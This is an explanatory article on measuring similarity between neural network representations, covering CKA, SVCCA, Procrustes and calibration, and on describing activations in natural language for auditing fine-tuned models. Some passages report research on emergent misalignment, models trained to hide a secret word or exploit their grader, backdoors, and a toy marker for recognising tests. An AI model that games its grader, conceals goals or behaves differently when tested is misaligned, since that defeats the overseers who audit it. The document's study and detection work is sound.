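# Comparing neural representations through natural language descriptions

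## What it means to compare two representations

Comparing neural representations means measuring how alike the internal states of two neural networks are when both receive the same inputs. This differs from comparing their outputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that similar internal states can still lead to different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from quite different internal states. Most work on the problem uses geometry to compute a similarity score from the internal states. Now that language models are good at describing things, researchers can also turn the internal states into text and compare the texts.

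### From a sentence to a table of numbers

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers per token and outputs another. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token.

When two models from the same family, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, process the sentence "The central bank raised interest rates again", they compute different amounts of numbers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3B model has 36 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, while the 7B model has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers. If each of the seven words is one token, the 3B model computes about 516,000 of these numbers for the sentence and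 the 7B model about 702,000.

One sentence gives little basis for comparing two models, so researchers run many inputs and collect the results in a table. Klabunde and colleagues define a representation as this table for one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron (here, one position in the list). With a language model, the researcher also has to choose which token to take the activations from, often the last one. For 300 prompts, layer 20 gives a 300 by 2,048 table in the small model and a 300 by 3,584 table in the large model.

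### Why the numbers do not line up

Subtracting one table from the other doesn't work here because the models differ in width, so the 3,000th number in the large model has no counterpart in the small one. Two models of equal width have the same problem, though it is harder to see, because numbers in the same position need not correspond.

Two representations can differ in the order of their neurons, because nothing in training ties a particular job to a particular position. The neuron that responds to money might be number 12 in one model and number 1,907 in the other. If you shuffle the neurons in a layer and rearrange the weights applied to their outputs to match, the network still computes exactly the same function.

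The axes are the harder part. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and model A produces (3, 4). The next layer multiplies these by its weights, say (2, 1), and adds the results to get 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. Model B is the same except that it rotates every activation a quarter turn, so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and rotates the weights the same way, to (−1, 2). The sum is still (−1)×(−4) + 2×3 = 10. B does everything A does, but cosine similarity, a standard score based on the angle between two lists, is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the value for directions that have nothing in common.

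Real language models have this freedom too. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on a theorem that one can rotate the activations passing between the blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this for a whole block, with its feed-forward neurons reordered as well. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that engineers must first rewrite models that use LayerNorm in an equivalent form before rotating them freely, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of each list of activations, which singles out one direction.

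These results show only that a rotated twin exists, not that training settles on arbitrary axes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that plain gradient descent makes all rotations equally likely if the random starting weights do. Klabunde and colleagues mention an exception. Researchers have built word representations so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and rotating them destroys that axis's meaning.

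The output position for class 5 represents class 5 in both networks, so outputs don't have this problem. A measure that ignored the order of outputs would wrongly treat two models that are certain of different answers as equivalent.

### Two routes

The geometric route compares relationships between inputs instead of matching coordinates. In both models, the sentence about interest rates may lie close to one about inflation and far from a soup recipe. Kornblith and colleagues measure how similar every pair of inputs is inside each model, then measure how well the two patterns of similarity agree. Their score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1. Scores of this kind, computed from the numbers alone, are geometric measures. A typical output is 0.999, which Zhu and colleagues got when they compared the first layer of Qwen2.5 3B before and after further training.

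The text route needs a describer, a system that takes an activation and writes about it. For the bank sentence, one model's activation might yield "financial news, central bank decision, a figure probably follows" and the other's "news report on monetary policy, formal tone". These examples are invented, but real descriptions read much like them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained describers for several models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Excerpts from the descriptions include "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" and "this is a safety evaluation context". Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a public demo that covers a Llama model and a Gemma model. The comparison then needs a text similarity, a score for how alike the two descriptions are.

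The second route compares the content of the representations. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that geometric scores give the degree of similarity "but not *how* or *why*". A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 doesn't show whether the model learned French or became less polite. However, the second route relies on a writer to describe each activation, and the writer can be vague or wrong.

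### Fine-tuning and the auditor's question

Much of the safety interest is in comparing a model with its own fine-tuned descendant. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Because the descendant starts as a copy, it inherits the original's width, neuron order and axes. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore makes sense for this kind of pair, at least while the fine-tuning stays light. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtract the activation before fine-tuning from the one after and have a describer put the difference into words.

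*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on just 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code can therefore behave very differently.

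To study such changes, researchers often break activations into smaller parts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) write in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that single neurons are poorly suited to this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and people or language models label it afterwards with phrases like "legal clauses". The kind of describer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained uses ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to compare models before and after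 fine-tuning and found several features for a "misaligned persona".

Checking any of these methods requires a case with a known answer. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular trait so that they can test whether a method finds it. The Taboo organisms that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used each conceal one secret word.

An auditor who has examined one version of a model will want to know whether the next version differs enough to need examining again. This question also arises under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet certain duties under the AI Act. The Code lets companies reuse earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate", according to its text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They may skip publishing summaries for a model that counts as "similarly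 safe or safer", according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They may also do without outside evaluators if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, a judgement based partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Benchmarks can miss a difference between two models if they test the wrong things. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Its score on graduate-level science questions changed little, from 33.3% to 35.7%, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled nearly doubled, from 13.3% to 25.3%. The effect also appeared in the 3B model, though not in the 14B model or in small models from two other families. A safety benchmark caught the change because someone ran it. The hope is that comparing models'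 internal representations would flag a change nobody had thought to test for.

### Four questions for a similarity measure

Comparing a representation with itself using CKA gives the maximum score of 1, as long as the activations vary at all. With text descriptions, the result depends on the settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their descriptions at random, so describing one activation twice will usually produce two different texts, and the similarity between them can fall below its maximum even though the activation is the same. A researcher can switch off the randomness, or measure how much repeated descriptions of one activation differ and use that as the baseline for no difference. Without either step, a score of 0.85 between two models is hard to interpret.

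*Which changes leave the score where it was?* Such a change is called an invariance of the measure. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of them:

| Change to the representation | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | kept | kept |
| Rotating or reflecting | kept | kept |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | all scaled alike | kept |
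| Adding the same list to every activation | kept | can change |
| Any reversible linear change, such as stretching one axis | can change | can change |
| A reversible linear change plus an added list | can change | can change |

A measure is not better just because it ignores more kinds of change. One argument for ignoring every reversible linear change is that the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to changes that stretch the activations. They also prove that a measure with this invariance gives every pair of models the same score when each activation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. These conditions ordinarily hold with 300 prompts and 2,048 numbers per activation.

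They tested this on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% at best for canonical correlation analysis, an older measure with the wider invariance. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. Even so, they call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation should count.

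Nobody can draw up such a table for text. The comparison omits whatever the describer doesn't mention, and what goes unmentioned varies from one activation to the next.

The size of a change in a representation is a poor guide to its importance, so it matters whether a similarity score registers small changes. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on three kinds of task and found that the layers that changed most were largely not the ones containing the components that drove performance. Zhu and colleagues found something similar for safety. They estimated two directions in activation space, one separating refusal from compliance and the other separating good reasoning from bad. The two overlapped only modestly, so most of the change from reasoning training was unrelated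 to safety, and a score that pools all directions will mostly reflect that larger, unrelated part.

They also found that, after the fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still predict from the activations, with about 98% accuracy, whether a request was harmful. But a second classifier could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. A description such as "a request for something dangerous" would have been true both before and after, so it would not have captured this change.

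The similarity score for two models always depends on the layer, the token and the inputs, so there is no single score until all three are fixed. For Qwen2.5 3B and its fine-tuned version, Zhu and colleagues report CKA values on harmful prompts from 0.999 at the first layer down to 0.459 at the last. At layer 23, counting from zero, the score was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. Deep in the 7B model the order reversed, with 0.713 on harmful prompts and 0.594 on harmless ones at layer 26. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that prompts mattered in their Taboo organisms, where prompts about the hidden word moved activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts did.

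When representations are compared through text, the result also depends on the describer, its instructions and the method for scoring the texts. Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions of model components vary with the prompt and with the model that writes them. The choice of layer can also determine the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model organism trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Describers trained at a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned that motive, while those trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often named the particular habits it had produced.

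## What CKA, SVCCA and activation correlation measure

Every geometric measure starts from two tables of activations, X for one model and Y for the other, with the same inputs in the same row order. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average activation, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change any of the scores. Activation correlation pairs single neurons across the two models, while CCA and SVCCA pair weighted sums of neurons. RSA and CKA compare how the inputs relate to one another in each model, without pairing neurons.

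### Pairing single neurons

Take one column from each table. The correlation between them is

r(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

where i runs over the inputs. If a neuron's values on four prompts are 3, 1, −2 and −2, and a neuron in the other model has 6, 2, −4 and −4, the correlation is 1, even though the second neuron's values are twice as large.

Nobody knows in advance which neurons correspond, so the researcher computes r for every pair and then matches them. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Its looser rule matches each neuron in the first network with its most correlated neuron in the second, even if that neuron is already matched. The stricter rule allows each neuron only one match and chooses the pairs that maximise the total correlation. Averaging r over the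 matched pairs gives a score for the layer.

In the first layer, the best pairs under the looser rule correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some neurons had a close match in the other network and others did not. Where the two rules disagreed, the strict one often produced much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, the strict rule pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

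Reordering the neurons or multiplying any neuron's activations by a positive number leaves this score unchanged, but rotation lowers it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each new neuron an even mix of the old two, so its correlation with either is 0.71 instead of 1.

### Pairing weighted sums of neurons

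Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) drops the assumption that single neurons correspond. It searches for a weighted sum of neurons in the first model and a weighted sum in the second that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = the largest r(Xw, Yv) over all weights w and v

It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller model has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations:

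ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Here p is the number of directions in the smaller model. The search covers every weighted sum, so a reversible linear change to either table does not change the score. For example, stretching one direction a thousandfold gives the same score.

When there are fewer prompts than numbers in each activation, the correlations from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are ordinarily all 1, even for unrelated models. CCA also gives the same weight to a direction the model barely uses as to its main one.

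Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step to deal with the second problem. SVCCA first applies a singular value decomposition to each table to find the directions along which the activations vary most (the principal components). It keeps enough of the top directions to account for 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. Rotating a model's activations or scaling them all by one number doesn't affect the result. Stretching some directions more than others can, because it may change which directions the first step keeps.

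Raghu and colleagues justify the cut by saying that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. They had good evidence that a network can do without most of its directions. When they kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. But they measured accuracy on only one task, and a direction that doesn't help classify images can still matter for something else.

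A later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions and gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the first model's activations.

### Comparing the inputs instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with each other and with neural networks but had no way of matching neurons. For each model, they compute how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. With 300 prompts, there are 44,850 pairs. They then correlate the two models' lists of values. The invariances depend on how they measure similarity. If they use straight-line distance, rotating the activations doesn't affect the result, but stretching one axis does.

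Linear CKA does nearly the same thing with dot products. Let K be the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in the first model, and L the same for the second. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with all their entries read as one long list. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be written in terms of neurons:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

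The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Apart from a factor that cancels, XᵀX contains the variances and covariances of the first model's neurons, YᵀY contains those of the second, and YᵀX contains the covariances between the two. This second form is easier to calculate by hand.

| Change to one model | Matched neuron correlation | CCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | RSA with straight-line distances |
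|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | same | same | same | same | same |
| Rotating | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | same | same | same | same | same |
| Stretching each neuron by its own positive factor | same | same | same only if step one keeps the same directions | changes | changes |
| Any reversible linear change | changes | same | same only if step one keeps the same directions | changes | changes |

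### Two models that differ in one direction

Suppose model A's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, each with variance 100. Model B has the same two directions and a third, uncorrelated with them, that has variance 10 and represents whether the input looks like a test.

The covariances between the models are 100 for the first shared direction, 100 for the second and 0 for everything else. Squaring and adding gives 100² + 100² = 20,000 for the top of the fraction. Model A's own covariances give √20,000 for the bottom. Model B's give √(100² + 100² + 10²) = √20,100. So

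CKA = 20,000 / (√20,000 × √20,100) ≈ 0.9975

The marker makes up 4.8% of B's variance, but CKA squares variances, which reduces the marker's share to 100 parts in 20,100, or 0.5%. The square root then halves the effect, so the score falls by only 0.25%. Kornblith and colleagues make this weighting explicit by writing CKA in a form that resembles CCA, but with each pair of directions weighted by the product of their variances.

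Mean canonical correlation does not detect the marker. A has only two directions, and each correlates perfectly with a direction in B, so the mean is 1. The average excludes the marker because A has no third direction to pair with it.

| Variance of the marker | Share of B's variance | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.99998 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.9975 | 1 |
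| 50 | 20% | 0.943 | 1 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.816 | 1 |

In the top row, SVCCA's first step would remove the marker, because B's other two directions already explain 99.5% of the variance. In the remaining rows, this step keeps the marker, but the score is still 1.

The marker can still be easy to use despite its small variance. If half the prompts look like tests, it could be about +3.2 on those and −3.2 on the others. A classifier using only this direction would then separate the prompts perfectly, and the model's next layer could do the same. A describer that wrote "looks like a test" only for B would also distinguish the two models.

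Now suppose A has a third direction of its own, also with variance 10, that tracks prompt length, which is unrelated to B's marker. The canonical correlations are now 1, 1 and 0, so their mean drops to 0.67, while CKA is 20,000 / 20,100, or 0.995. CCA gives this minor direction a third of the weight and CKA gives it almost none, in both cases regardless of what the direction is for.

A score of 0.9975 between a model and its fine-tuned version does show that something changed, though not what.

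The same weighting can also give a high CKA to two models that have almost nothing in common. Suppose the models share only their response to one extreme prompt out of 300, on which both have a value of 1,000 in a direction where every other prompt is at 0. That prompt gives the direction a variance of about 3,333. If each model also has two directions of variance 100 that are unrelated to the other's, their CKA is about 0.998, slightly higher than for the two models that agree on everything but the marker.

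All these variances depend on the prompts the researcher chose. If no prompt in the set looks like a test, the marker's variance is 0 and all the measures give a perfect score.

### Checking scores against behaviour

Researchers long chose among these measures largely by intuition about which differences a measure should ignore. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed checking the measures against what the networks could do. A good score should change when a change to the network affects its behaviour and stay the same otherwise. Most of their tests used BERT, an early transformer whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

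They compared PWCCA, CKA and an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one table until it lies as close as possible to the other and adds up the squared differences that remain:

distance = the smallest ‖Y − XR‖² over all rotations (and reflections) R

They first scaled every table to the same overall size, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. For models A and B above, the distance is about 0.048, or 2.4% of its range. This is roughly ten times the share of CKA's range that the marker takes up.

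Their first test measured noise, using five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. They measured the distance from each layer in one model to every layer in both. Corresponding layers should be close. But according to PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the seed affected the distance more than changing the layer did. CKA could separate the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes could do so only once the layers were four or five apart.

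In the second test, which ran the opposite way, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on the rest to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds. With CKA, deletions in BERT's last layer became detectable only after 97% of the components were gone, about 745 of the 768. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Deletions became detectable at about 85% of the components with Procrustes (accuracy 70%) and about 55% with PWCCA (accuracy 75%).

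The problem in the two-model example also appears in CKA's result on a real network, where the small components carried information about sentiment but CKA gave them almost no weight. However, the threshold is demanding for an auditor. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so its owner doesn't need to allow for variation between random seeds, and a much smaller drop in similarity could be meaningful.

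They then turned both tests into a larger benchmark. For each collection of models or layers, they took the most accurate one as the reference and computed how far every other one was from it, first in accuracy and then in the measure's distance. A measure scores well if the two rankings agree. The rank correlations for the language models were:

| What varied | Behaviour tested | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
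|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Film-review sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film-review sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
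| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The fourth row is the most encouraging for safety work. It covers 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, and these still tracked the hidden difference to some extent. The last two rows cover the same kind of comparison with other tests and other models, where the measures were close to useless. An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden difference is can't tell which of these situations applies.

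Procrustes was never far behind the leader, and Ding and colleagues thought it a promising basis for new measures.

Their benchmark treats behaviour as the ground truth. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for similarity measures, calls this grounding by prediction and pairs it with grounding by design, in which the researcher builds groups of models that are alike within a group and different between groups, then checks whether a measure can sort them. In a case like the test marker, if B behaves just like A on every prompt in the benchmark, a measure scores well under grounding by prediction for rating them identical, but grounding by design can count the marker as a real difference because someone put it there. Ding and colleagues similarly suggested testing interpretability tools more generally on models with deliberately built backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave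 on certain inputs.

### Scores that rise with model size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many raw similarity scores, including Procrustes scores, rise as models get bigger even when the representations are unrelated.

Width is one cause. If the two tables are independent noise, the true covariances between them are zero, but the covariances measured in a finite sample are slightly off. Linear CKA squares and adds these errors, and wider models have more of them. For noise with variance 1 in every direction, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared errors is d₁d₂ / (n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the widths and n is the number of inputs. When both widths equal d, linear CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 300 prompts and 2,048 numbers per activation, two tables of noise would score about 0.87. Real activations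 concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower but still above zero.

Having more layers makes the problem worse because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B have 1,008 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,008 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

Their remedy is to shuffle. Keep X as it is, put the rows of Y in random order so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score. In their simulations they did this 200 times, pooled the results with the real score and took the 95th percentile as a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

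(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.87, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.23. If the researcher reports the best match over all layers, each shuffle must go through the same search.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models of text and models of images come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. In a test on 204 pairs of language and vision models, raw linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, which fell to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

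Measures based on nearest neighbours hardly changed, and their correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each input, these measures find the k closest inputs in each model (k was 10) and count how many appear on both lists. The chance level is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree about which inputs are close together, but not about how far apart they are.

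Calibration corrects the low end of the scale, but the test marker causes a problem at the high end. With a threshold of 0.5, calibration lowers the raw score from 0.9975 to 0.995.

Comparing each prompt's nearest neighbours in A and B works better, at least on the toy models. Suppose there are 1,024 prompts, half of which look like tests, and they are normally distributed along the two shared directions. In A, about half of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours are of its own kind. In B, the marker separates the two kinds by 6.3, which is more than the usual distance to the tenth neighbour, so nearly all ten are of the same kind. The overlap between a prompt's neighbours in A and in B therefore drops to a little over half. This result depends on A having so few directions. With fifty directions of variance 100, the average squared distance between two prompts is 10,000, and the marker adds only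 40 to it.

Other evaluations, including work by Klabunde and colleagues, have found that measures with different invariances can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about the same models. Reporting a single raw CKA value without a baseline or second measure is now hard to defend.

### Is ignoring rotations a virtue?

CCA, CKA, Procrustes and the neighbour counts all give the same score when a representation is rotated. The usual justification is that a rotated transformer can produce the same output and that plain gradient descent does not depend on the choice of axes. The point about training is weaker for language models, which are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size for each weight separately and so does depend on the axes.

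Rotation also doesn't leave the output unchanged everywhere in the network. Each block has a feed-forward part, or MLP, whose hidden units are neurons in a stricter sense than positions in a list of activations, because each unit passes its number through a nonlinear function on its own. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it leaves (3, 4) as it is. But rotating (3, 4) by a quarter turn first gives (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3). Rotating back then gives (3, 0), so the 4 is lost. Rotating the hidden units therefore generally changes the network's output, although reordering them does not.

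So the axes are real at that point, but that doesn't show that they mean anything. For years most interpretability researchers thought they mostly didn't, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A result from Raghu and colleagues fits this view. Keeping 100 neurons of a layer gave lower accuracy than keeping its top 20 SVCCA directions, so each direction seemed to be spread over at least five neurons.

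Several researchers argued the opposite in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the share depends on how one counts weak activations and on what qualifies as one job.

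The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers (the parts that the model selects for each token) raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judging model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

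In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, so its output connects two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

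inneratom-ai (2026) pushed back on this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeating the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so there may be far too many to read even if each one is readable.

These findings are about neurons within one model, whereas ignoring rotations is mainly useful for comparing two. A neuron with a clear function in one network may have no counterpart in another, as Li and colleagues saw with their image networks, and none of the 2026 results shows that separately trained language models end up with the same neurons. Researchers comparing the activations passed between blocks in two unrelated models still have little choice but to ignore rotations. Doing so loses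 more information in the hidden layers. CKA would be the same whether model B kept its test marker in one neuron or spread it over five hundred, but someone going through the neurons could find the marker only in the first case.

Each neuron in a fine-tuned model already corresponds to a neuron in its parent, and a measure that ignores rotations discards this correspondence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use it to compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning in model organisms that include backdoored and emergently misaligned models. They report that this helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which suggests that a label written for a neuron in the base model will often still fit after fine-tuning.

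## How an activation is turned into text

Some methods label a single unit of a network, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, with a phrase that should hold for every input. Others answer questions about one activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without being given a question, and their training includes turning the text back into an activation.

### Labelling single units

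The oldest approach starts from examples. A researcher runs many inputs through a network, keeps the ones that excite a unit most and asks what they have in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues automated this for image networks in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They collected the image regions that most excited each of 17,000 neurons in seven networks, and crowd workers wrote nearly 60,000 descriptions of them. Their system, MILAN, learned from these to describe new neurons. It looks for the description d with the highest value of

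log p(d | regions) − log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second penalises descriptions that would fit almost any neuron, such as "objects". MILAN could produce labels as specific as the top boundaries of horizontal objects, but its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

The same method works for language models. Feldhus and Kopf report that Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL using the passages that activated them most. Other researchers then did the same for SAE features.

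Bills and colleagues also introduced what became the usual test of a label. A second language model, the simulator, receives only the label and a new passage, and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activity. If the label is "words about money", the simulator should predict a high value for "bank" and a low one for "again". Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 GPT-2 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Later tests are easier. In one called detection, the model only decides whether a passage would activate the unit at all. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for neuron descriptions comes from this easier kind of test, so it isn't comparable with the GPT-2 result.

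A label can also predict a unit's activity for the wrong reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a label for something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to will predict its activity just as well, until the two stop occurring together in the data. Feldhus and Kopf consider causal tests the most rigorous. These tests activate the unit artificially and check whether the model's output changes as expected from the label.

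The main limitation for comparing models is that a label describes the unit, not the input. To describe one activation this way, a researcher has to list its active features and look up their labels. The list omits anything the SAE has no feature for, and the "legal clauses" feature gets the same label in every activation that contains it.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to label a feature using only the feature's direction and no examples. It inserts the direction into the model's own activations while the model processes a fixed prompt. The trained model can label features that were not in its training set. Neuronpedia found that the describing half of an NLA can sometimes label features this way without extra training, though its developers don't know why.

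### Asking questions about an activation

A language model can also take a whole activation as input. Early methods such as Patchscopes inserted the activation into the prompt of an unmodified model, which had not been trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation replaces a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes fine-tuning as the remedy for this mismatch, but adds that what the model learns may not generalise.

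The training data came from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). They had a language model write instructions for an assistant, along with questions and answers about how the assistant would then behave. They ran the instructions through a target model and recorded its activations at layer 15. They then inserted these activations at the bottom of a second model, the decoder, and trained it to answer the questions correctly. In one example, a user asks for the next response to contain a paradox about quantum mechanics, and then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The decoder is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes.

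If the decoder had the activations for the instruction itself, it could just repeat the instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore hid those activations in part of the data and kept only the ones for the conversation that followed, which the instruction still influences. Their dataset had 16,732 training pairs, all about how an assistant behaves.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to about a million examples. It added yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no human labels. In that task, the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

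An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the method scales the target's activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h and adds it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scaling lets one oracle accept activations from several layers, as well as the difference between two activations. It also discards the activation's length, so tripling the length without changing the direction produces exactly the same input. NLAs rescale activations too. Text therefore has at least one exactly known invariance, to activation length, that linear CKA lacks. Multiplying every activation in the table by the same factor doesn't change the CKA score, but lengthening the activations for only some prompts generally would.

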